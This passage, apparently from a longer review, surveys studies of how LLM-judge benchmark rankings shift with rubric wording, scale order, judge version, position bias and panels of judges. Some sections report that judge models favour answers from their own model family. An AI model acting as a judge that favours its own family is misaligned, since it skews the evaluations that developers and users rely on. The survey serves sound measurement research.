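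This can reverse a ranking of judge models. Guerdan and colleagues tested five models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human ratings. They measured how often each judge agreed with the human raters on whether to remove a comment, counting a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label. Each rater had given only one answer per comment, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how many of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it.

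| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude is the better judge if the share is 20 percent or less, and Mistral Small is better if it is 30 percent or more. The usual method is to pick the judge that most often matches the majority label, and that judge is Claude in every row. Nobody asked the raters which other answers they would have accepted, so we can't tell from the data which judge is better.

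In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that careless mistakes by human raters usually affected the choice of judge less than requiring a single answer did when both answers were reasonable. The mistakes change the human labels, which are the same for every judge. Requiring a single answer also changes the judges' ratings, and people and models may tend toward opposite answers. With a "maybe" option for these cases, one rating per item was as good for choosing a judge as three were without it.

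## How much does the wording of the rubric matter?

Rewording a judge's instructions can nearly triple the share of a model's answers that the judge labels harmful, even when the definition of "harmful" stays the same. The models' ranking usually changes much less, because wording that makes the judge stricter tends to raise every model's rate. Models with similar rates can still change places.

### Twelve prompts, one definition of harm

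In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) tested this on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 requests for harmful content, including help with cybercrime, misinformation and copyrighted text. Six models answered each request once. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the only judge, and labelled every answer harmful or not harmful. The ranking runs from the lowest share of harmful answers to the highest.

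Zhang wrote 12 prompts for the judge. In six, Zhang told the judge to break an answer into separate claims and check each one, and in the other six, to give one overall verdict. Within each group of six, three prompts gave the judge the role of a safety expert and three did not. The prompts in each set of three differed only in wording. All 12 defined a harmful answer as one that gives specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request.

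Prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different results. Three prompts asked for an overall verdict without giving the judge a role. The judge called 31.8 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric", 20.3 percent with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5 percent with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

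The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge called harmful. It shows the range over all 12 prompts and the results for four of them, all of which gave the judge an expert role.

| Model | Range over 12 prompts | Claim by claim, wording 2 | Claim by claim, wording 3 | Overall verdict, wording 1 | Overall verdict, wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3–37.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 37.4 |
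| GLM-5 | 7.9–26.6 | 8.3 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8–21.9 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9–17.7 | 3.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2–5.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0–4.2 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model's rate varied by an average of 13.4 points across all 12 prompts, and by an average of up to 10.8 points across prompts that differed only in wording. The choices a benchmark designer would probably think about had smaller effects. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim check raised the average rate by about 3 points, and leaving out the expert role raised it by 1.5 points.

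The order of the models changed less than their rates did. The mean Kendall's tau between two prompts was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DeepSeek came last under every prompt, and MiniMax came first or tied for first.

Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the requests and counted how often at least two prompts ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6 percent of resamples for GLM and Sonnet, 67.9 percent for Kimi and Sonnet, and 55.8 percent for GPT-4.1 and Kimi. The two safest models, MiniMax and GPT-4.1, switched order between prompts in 51.5 percent of resamples, although Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable.

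These percentages overstate how often a change of prompt swaps two models, because a pair counts even if only one of the 12 prompts gives a different result. On the full set of requests, no prompt ranked Kimi as safer than GPT-4.1, although one tied them. The only pairs that reversed were GLM with Sonnet and Kimi with Sonnet.

### Rewording as a change of strictness

Suppose the judge calls an answer harmful if its harmfulness is above a threshold. If a new wording lowers the threshold, each model's rate of harmful answers rises by the share of its answers that fall between the old threshold and the new one. Two models change places only if the rate of the model that had the lower one rises more than the other's, by more than the original gap between them.

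In the table's two claim-by-claim columns, moving from the second wording to the third raised DeepSeek's rate by 20 points and GPT-4.1's by 2, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. The rates changed less between the two overall-verdict columns, yet two models swapped places. GLM's rate started 1.8 points below Sonnet's, then rose by 7.1 points while Sonnet's rose by 5.1, so Sonnet ended up looking slightly safer.

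Most of the borderline answers concerned copyright. Changing the judge's prompt shifted the share of answers it called harmful by up to 39.6 points for the 100 copyright requests, and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. The six models' average harmful rate ranged from 5.7 to 17.6 percent, depending on the prompt. Because the other categories varied so little, the copyright requests must account for at least three quarters of that difference.

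Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about these answers, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm may also contribute to the variation. A song lyric is not obviously "actionable information", so the definition leaves it unclear whether reciting one is harmful, and small differences in wording could change the verdict. A separate definition for copyright might remove much of the variation.

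The judge labeled MiniMax's answers harmful more often when it checked them claim by claim (2.8 percent on average) than when it gave an overall verdict (0.4 percent). For the other five models, the claim-by-claim prompts gave lower rates. A single threshold does not explain both shifts, so the structure of the prompt seems to have affected which answers the judge labeled harmful, as well as how many.

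It is also unclear why some wordings were stricter. In all four sets of prompts, the third wording gave the highest rates for every model except MiniMax. Zhang points out that two of these four prompts called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the other two gave it no role and had the same effect.

The experiment cannot show which prompt is right, because no humans labelled the answers. DeepSeek's true rate under the definition could be near 13 percent, near 37 percent or outside that range. Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified but not necessarily inaccurate, and suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings. The ranking was less stable in a second experiment that also varied the judge model.

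### Do other judges react to rewording?

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models on 12 datasets, with five versions of each judge prompt. They asked the judge "Is the response understandable?" in one version and whether the response was clear and easy to comprehend in another. Human annotators had confirmed that the versions described the same task.

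Subasic and colleagues measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When they repeated a fixed prompt, kappa was 0.89. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.69 for whether an answer was supported by the evidence, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.28 for the general quality of open-ended answers. Ten people working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

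Subasic and colleagues also found that rewording could reverse model rankings, mainly on the more objective tasks, even though agreement on individual items was higher there. Agreement on items is therefore a poor predictor of whether rankings will stay the same.

Some judges are less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compared three prompts and measured how well each judge's verdicts matched the reference labels. For two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the average score varied by less than one point across the prompts. But for a particular judge and language, the best and worst prompts often differed by more than 5 points. *PRIMEAPE* ranked the judges, so it does not show whether changing the prompt would reorder the models they judge.

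### Reversing the numbers on the scale

A rubric can steer a judge through its numbers as well as its wording. Most rubrics attach numbers to descriptions, such as 5 for "excellent" and 1 for "very poor". In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions in place, so that 1 meant "excellent". They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back. A judge that follows the descriptions should get the same score either way.

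Judges do not always give the same scores when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed more scores than repeating the original rubric did. The table shows four judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, where the researchers also compared how the summarising systems ranked.

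| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal | Tau between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 0.82 |

Reversal lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only 4, yet Gemma's ranking of the systems was more stable. A likely reason is that Gemma's scores changed in much the same way for every system. GPT-5.4 is also less consistent from one run to the next, so its ranking might have shifted even without the reversal.

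On BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task, five of the seven judges produced the same ranking in both directions. GPT-4o mini's tau was only 0.29, and the top system changed for two judges.

Averaging the scores from the original and reversed scales brought the judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. Part of that gain comes from scoring twice. In 20 comparisons with four of the judges, using one run of each scale never clearly beat both running the original scale twice and running the reversed scale twice.

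### Reordering the options and the criteria

A rubric with five described scores resembles a multiple-choice question, and judges may choose an option because of where it appears. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, put the five scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20 percent of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent, while GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias.

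The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

Xu and colleagues measured rankings as well as scores, but only among four answers to the same prompt. The top-ranked answer under the usual order of options differed from the one under an average over the ten orders for 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This matters to anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several drafts. It is weaker evidence about leaderboards, where such changes can cancel out over many prompts.

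Some of these changes may only reflect broken ties. A judge that gives whole-number scores often rates two answers equally, and averaging the scores over ten orders separates them. That would help explain why the top answer changed for 21 to 38 percent of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Showing them worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the positional preference by about a third. For most of the judges that benefited, averaging over three random orders gave most of the gain in agreement with human ratings.

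### Reversing the criterion

Unlike the changes so far, the one that Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* should affect the verdict. They had a language model take criteria that doctors had written for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and rewrite each one to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same answer under both versions.

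The verdict reversed as expected for only 16.8 percent of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2 percent of answers from a Llama model. In most of the other cases, the judge ruled that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite.

Some of those double failures may be legitimate. If one criterion requires recommending a drug and the other requires advising against it, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but do not report how many had this problem. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and comparing an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge told the two answers apart correctly in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8 percent.

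Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is weaker evidence of a faulty judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

All these tests looked at verdicts on single items from one small judge model, so they do not show how a leaderboard would change. But if a judge rejects an answer regardless of the criterion, its verdict would not help compare models, and the scores would understate real differences in quality.

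### Fixing the meaning of a rubric in advance

One response to these problems is to settle the interpretation of a rubric once, before any scoring. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS that does this in three steps:

- A language model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which then stays fixed for every text.
- The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes supporting passages that a program can check against the text.
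- A statistical model converts the results to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored.

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with four judge models on student essays, summaries and descriptions generated from data. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.44 when it applied the rubric directly and 0.71 with RULERS. RULERS did better than four other methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and judge.

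The fixed checklist accounts for only part of the improvement. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, letting the model reinterpret the rubric for each text lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07. On the same essays, the statistical conversion alone raised agreement for direct scoring from 0.46 to 0.54, well below the 0.71 that RULERS reached.

RULERS also remained fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reversed or paraphrased the original rubric. But a fixed checklist can still misinterpret the rubric. When they generated the checklist three times, the runs differed considerably in the kind of evidence the items required. Two leaderboards that fixed different checklists could each be consistent and still rank the models differently. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores and did not rank any models.

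A fixed checklist also leaves open how much each criterion should count. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that many rubrics list criteria, such as safety and concision, without explaining what to do when they conflict. If one answer is safer and the other more concise, such a rubric does not determine a winner, and a judge that picks one is choosing the weights itself. The paper proposes first checking whether every weighting the rubric allows gives the same winner. Like the mix of younger and older voters, the choice of weights can change which model ranks first.

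### Scoring by rubric or choosing between two answers

A benchmark can do without a rubric by asking which of two answers is better. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks with 51 practising lawyers. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by other legal experts or chose the better answer in each possible pair.

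Choosing between pairs of answers recovered the intended order much better than scoring them with a rubric, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 against 0.15. The difference was smaller for single judgments. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9 percent of pairs, and it scored higher on the rubric in 54.2 percent, counting ties as half. The gap between the correlations is larger because each correlation pools about 50 judgments per task, which turns a modest but consistent preference into a nearly perfect order. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

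The rubrics did badly partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Eight judge models also recovered the intended order better by choosing between answers than by scoring them. For GPT-5.4, deductions for faults cancelled much of what the better answers had earned, and ignoring them improved the result substantially.

But the excellent answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer won 43.7 percent of these comparisons, down from 70.3 percent before the change.

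If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the two win rates are

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

where L is the advantage from length and Q is everything else. Solving these gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the original preference went with length. With answers of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57 percent of the time. That is not far above the 54.2 percent for rubric scores, although the two figures cover different mixes of pairs.

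The experiment is therefore weak evidence that pairwise choice is better at recognising quality, but it does show that two common ways of asking the same lawyers about the same tasks can produce very different rankings. The experiment ranked three quality levels from one model, so it is still unclear how much the choice of method would change a leaderboard of different models.

### Adjusting for length and style

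A leaderboard that adjusts for length tries to separate L from Q for every model. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γx))

Here x is the difference in length between the two answers, and γ measures how strongly length affects the vote. The leaderboard then ranks models by a and b alone to estimate which model would win if the answers were equally long. The same method works for headings, lists and other formatting.

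Suppose model A wins 55 percent of its votes against model B, a lead of 0.20 in the exponent. If A's answers are longer and the extra length is worth 0.30, then a − b is −0.10. A would win only 47.5 percent of votes at equal length, so the same votes would now rank B higher. Adjusting for length and formatting also changed the order of the leading models on Chatbot Arena's hard prompts. AlpacaEval introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024.

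Adjusting the ranking for length adds a criterion, that length should not count, so the adjusted ranking is not simply a corrected version of the original. The criterion is reasonable if voters reward padding, but less so if the longer answer is better because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the length and the vote. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their lawyers, since good legal work often takes more words to deal with unusual cases.

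## Does changing the judge model change the order?

Running the same judge model twice usually produces almost the same ranking. But replacing it with a different judge can reverse the order of a fifth or more of the model pairs, even when both judges come from the same developer.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured both effects by running four judge models ten times each over the same set of answers. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assessed ten candidate models on three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard (500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each candidate's answer with one from a fixed reference model, and win rate determines the ranking. On MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval 2.

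### One judge, ten runs

Ayyagari set each judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Some verdicts still changed from run to run. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests a server is handling, but Ayyagari did not test them.

In the table, a changed verdict means two runs gave different results for the same comparison. The last column gives the share of run pairs whose top fives contained different models.

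| Judge | Changed verdicts, Arena-Hard | Changed verdicts, AlpacaEval 2 | Average tau between runs, Arena-Hard | Different top five, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.98 | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 0.90 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 0.92 | 53% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed roughly 40 percent of the time.

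These changes mostly average out over a whole benchmark. If a judge prefers a candidate's answer with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one verdict. Ignoring ties, if two runs disagree on a share F of n prompts, the gap between two candidates' win rates varies between runs with a standard deviation of

√(F/n)

For Gemini on AlpacaEval this is 0.8 points, so a 2-point lead would reverse in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent, only 0.3 points apart. The formula predicts they would swap places in about 36 percent of runs, and they swapped in four of the ten.

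Small gaps between candidates can make a judge's ranking unstable even when its verdicts are very consistent. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place, so its top five often changed. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Gemini's top three and top five never changed, and every judge kept the same model in first place throughout.

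The real rates of change may be higher, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored responses, which would hide some changes. If the service reused responses more often for Haiku, that could explain part of Haiku's consistency.

### A new version of the same judge

As judges on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ordered five of the 45 pairs of candidates differently (tau = 0.78). Two runs of the same version differed on only about two pairs. The comparison between versions also pools ten runs of each, which removes most of the chance variation, so the upgrade probably caused most of the difference.

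Upgrading a judge model can also change how strict it is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. All five version changes in the study shifted scores by more than chance could explain.

When a leaderboard adds models over time, switching to a stricter version of the judge makes new models look worse than they are if older models keep their old scores. Scoring every model with the same version avoids the problem, but the old version may no longer be available. During Sunkavalli's study, access to Sonnet 4 ended before it had scored the English essays.

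### Judges from different developers

The next table compares the rankings that Ayyagari's judges produced.

| Judges | Tau, Arena-Hard | Pairs reversed, of 45 | Tau, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | – |

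Judge models from the same developer do not always produce more similar rankings than judges from different developers. On Arena-Hard, Haiku's ranking was closer to Gemini's than to either Sonnet model's.

A length limit cut off about 13 percent of the candidates' answers on Arena-Hard, and judges may penalise unfinished answers differently. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval, where Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on all but one pair. Truncation may therefore explain much of the disagreement on Arena-Hard, although the two benchmarks also use different prompts and reference models. All four judges ran on the cloud platform of Google, Ayyagari's employer, and might behave differently elsewhere.

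Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as Claude Opus 4.5 beating the older Opus 4.1, based mostly on developers' product tiers, model generations and public leaderboards. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge that tested them.

An ordering failed if even one run contradicted it. If each judge's majority result counts instead, ten of the 15 hold. In three of the seven failures, the judges disagreed about the winner, and in two, one judge changed its answer between runs. In the other two, every judge preferred the model that Ayyagari had expected to lose, so the expectation may have been wrong. In one of those two, the losing model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote answers 43 percent shorter than its rival's, and adjusting for length made the result depend on the judge. Ayyagari chose the 15 orderings, so the failure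 rate does not apply to published comparisons in general.

### Comparing judges with human voters

Ayyagari's study measured whether judges agree with one another, but not whether they agree with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested agreement with people on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which a human voter had picked a winner. Five judges assessed each pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a tie if a judge's pick changed with the order. They ranked the nine candidates by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

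| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs reversed, of 36 | Same verdict in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 85% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 81% |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The two small judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched the voters better than the larger Claude models did. This does not mean they are more accurate, because the larger models might give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, although the study did not test that. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

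Collecting more verdicts from the same judge did not solve the problem. In 23 of the pairs, one model won at least 60 percent of the human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reliably pick that model in 22 of them. Opus failed in eight, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

### Why the size of the effect varies

Other studies that changed the judge found anything from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement between rankings, partly because the candidate models differ more in quality in some studies than in others. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 advertising and marketing professionals compare ideas from 16 candidate models. Three judge models then assessed the same 11,012 pairs with three different prompts. Across the three types of task, the Spearman correlation between a judge model's ranking and the human ranking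 ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, with an average of 0.34.

The candidates were so close that the best would beat the worst only 61 percent of the time. Each task's human ranking also used about a third of the votes, or roughly 460 comparisons per model, so each win rate had a standard error of about 2 percentage points. So even a judge with exactly the professionals' taste would not have reproduced their order perfectly. But the same noise affected every judge's score, and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.43 while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.23, so the choice of judge probably mattered too.

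A difference in strictness has much less effect on the order. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which ranks AI agents on research tasks, judges from DeepSeek and Qwen disagreed on 7 percent of pass-or-fail verdicts. In nine out of ten of those cases, DeepSeek's judge failed work that Qwen's passed. The two judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, and mainly neighbouring agents changed places. DeepSeek's judge was stricter, but apparently about equally so with every agent.

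The effect of changing the judge also depends on the score. *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced the judge in a ranking of 11 candidates, and the correlation between the two judges' results was 0.66 for questions that had an answer and 0.91 for a broader accuracy score. The broader score was probably more stable because it also included questions that had no answer, which a keyword check scored instead of a judge.

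*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether candidates act on needs that a user has only implied. It ranked seven candidates with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and the correlations between the overall rankings ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges at offering something useful after the user had finished a task. Its lead with OpenAI's judge was 25.5 points, large enough that it stayed first when the lead shrank to 8.2 with Anthropic's judge and 5.0 with Moonshot's.

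Sunkavalli's audit included a pre-registered test of whether strictness changes rankings, but the test ranked the 12 judges instead of candidates. It ordered them by how well their essay scores agreed with human scores, before and after removing each judge's average strictness. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference in agreement of only 0.029, and chance alone could have produced 0.107. The test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.11, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst judge. It therefore gives little evidence either way about the order of judges, and none about the order of candidates.

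### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge that favours certain models can change their order, and judges may favour their own answers or those of related models. Arena reported in September 2026 that judges chose their own answers 70 percent more often than human voters did. In Ayyagari's study, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges put Qwen first.

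Such results are hard to interpret because a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Han and Kim compared each judge's average score for a developer's models with the human voters' average for the same models. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
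| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Flash-Lite seems to favour Google, its own developer, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured Google's models almost as much, so a bias towards the judge's own developer is not needed to explain the result. Voters had ranked Google's and OpenAI's models in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. If a judge shares the voters' preferences but applies them more consistently than individual voters do, it will exaggerate those differences. This would also explain how Haiku and Flash-Lite could differ from the voters by more than 10 points and still produce nearly the same ranking.

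Opus and Sonnet ranked Anthropic's models higher than the voters did. Both put Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters put it seventh. The two judges may prefer models from their own developer, but OpenAI's Luna favoured Anthropic's models even more.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated family preference from quality by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers. It used pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and the larger model in each family judged answers to 194 prompts, excluding its own. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

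When Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed, the difference between Qwen and Yi disappeared. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers the same extra support. The average across the four families was 6.7 points. For scale, that is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in an AlpacaEval top ten (the median gap was 1.1 points).

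Human judgments of quality did not explain the boost that judges gave to text from their own model family. Familiarity might explain part of it, because this text was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the boost by 61 percent, but that does not prove that familiarity caused it.

Other studies find effects of different sizes, and some find none, so no single correction would suit every judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, showed no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families.

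Judges can favor their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8 percent. Seven of the eight judges still showed the bias when the rubric was removed.

### Which answer comes first

Many judges also favour an answer because of its position. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the first answer won 78 percent of the time, and swapping the answers changed the winner in 55 percent of pairs. Choosing at random would change the winner only half the time, so the judges must have been responding to position.

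Position effects can leave a ranking intact if they are the same for every candidate. Suppose a judge simply picks the first answer in a share r of comparisons, and the candidate wins a share w of the rest. If the reference answer always comes first, the candidate's score is

(1 − r)w

If the judge sees both orders and a changed winner counts as a tie, the score is

(1 − r)w + r/2

A judge model may pick whichever answer comes first in some share of comparisons, regardless of quality. If that share is the same for every candidate, the ranking stays the same whether the reference always comes first or both orders are used, though the gaps shrink. But the share may be higher for a candidate whose answers are often close in quality to the reference. Suppose it is 40 percent for A and 20 percent for B, and that in the remaining comparisons A beats the reference 70 percent of the time and B 60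 percent. B then leads by 48 to 42 percent when the reference always comes first, while A leads by 62 to 58 percent when both orders are used.

Ayyagari always showed the reference first in the main experiment. In an earlier test, the same model won in both orders, but the two models clearly differed in strength, and position matters least in such comparisons.

A judge can be consistent and still have a strong position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves across runs, but the share of wins they gave the first answer was 19 points from an even split for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 0.2 points.

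Norman and colleagues also ranked the judges themselves by how well they matched the reference labels on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. A judge that does well on one benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for another kind of task.

### Do judges follow their own rubric scores?

Judges may also base their verdicts on something other than the rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from the five scores, a formula such as

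overall = b₀ + b₁(correctness) + … + b₅(style) + remainder

should predict it with a small remainder. The remainder accounted for 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, 45 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52 to 61 percent for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71 percent with reasoning turned on and up to 90 percent without. Allowing for curves and interactions between criteria explained only a few points more.

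Some of the remainder may be legitimate. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's domain, so correctness might count most for a mathematics question and style for a poem. A formula with one set of weights for all questions cannot capture these differences.

The criteria were also less distinct than the rubric suggests, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. Separate leaderboards for safety and style, for example, would look almost the same even if the models really ranked differently on the two.

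When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into the benchmark's final ratings, the criteria explained nearly all the variation. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is. Averaging over 500 prompts would also remove most random variation, as it did in Ayyagari's re-runs, so the good fit alone does not show that the ranking is wrong. But averaging does not remove a consistent preference for something outside the rubric, and readers cannot tell from the final ratings whether the judge has one.

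### Do panels of judges help?

A common remedy is to use several judges and average their scores or take a majority vote. This works well against preferences that the judges do not share. If one of five judges gives models from its own family a 7-point advantage and the others are neutral, averaging reduces the advantage to 1.4 points. But if all five judges give long answers a 7-point advantage, averaging does not reduce it.

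Shared mistakes also reduce how much each extra judge adds. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

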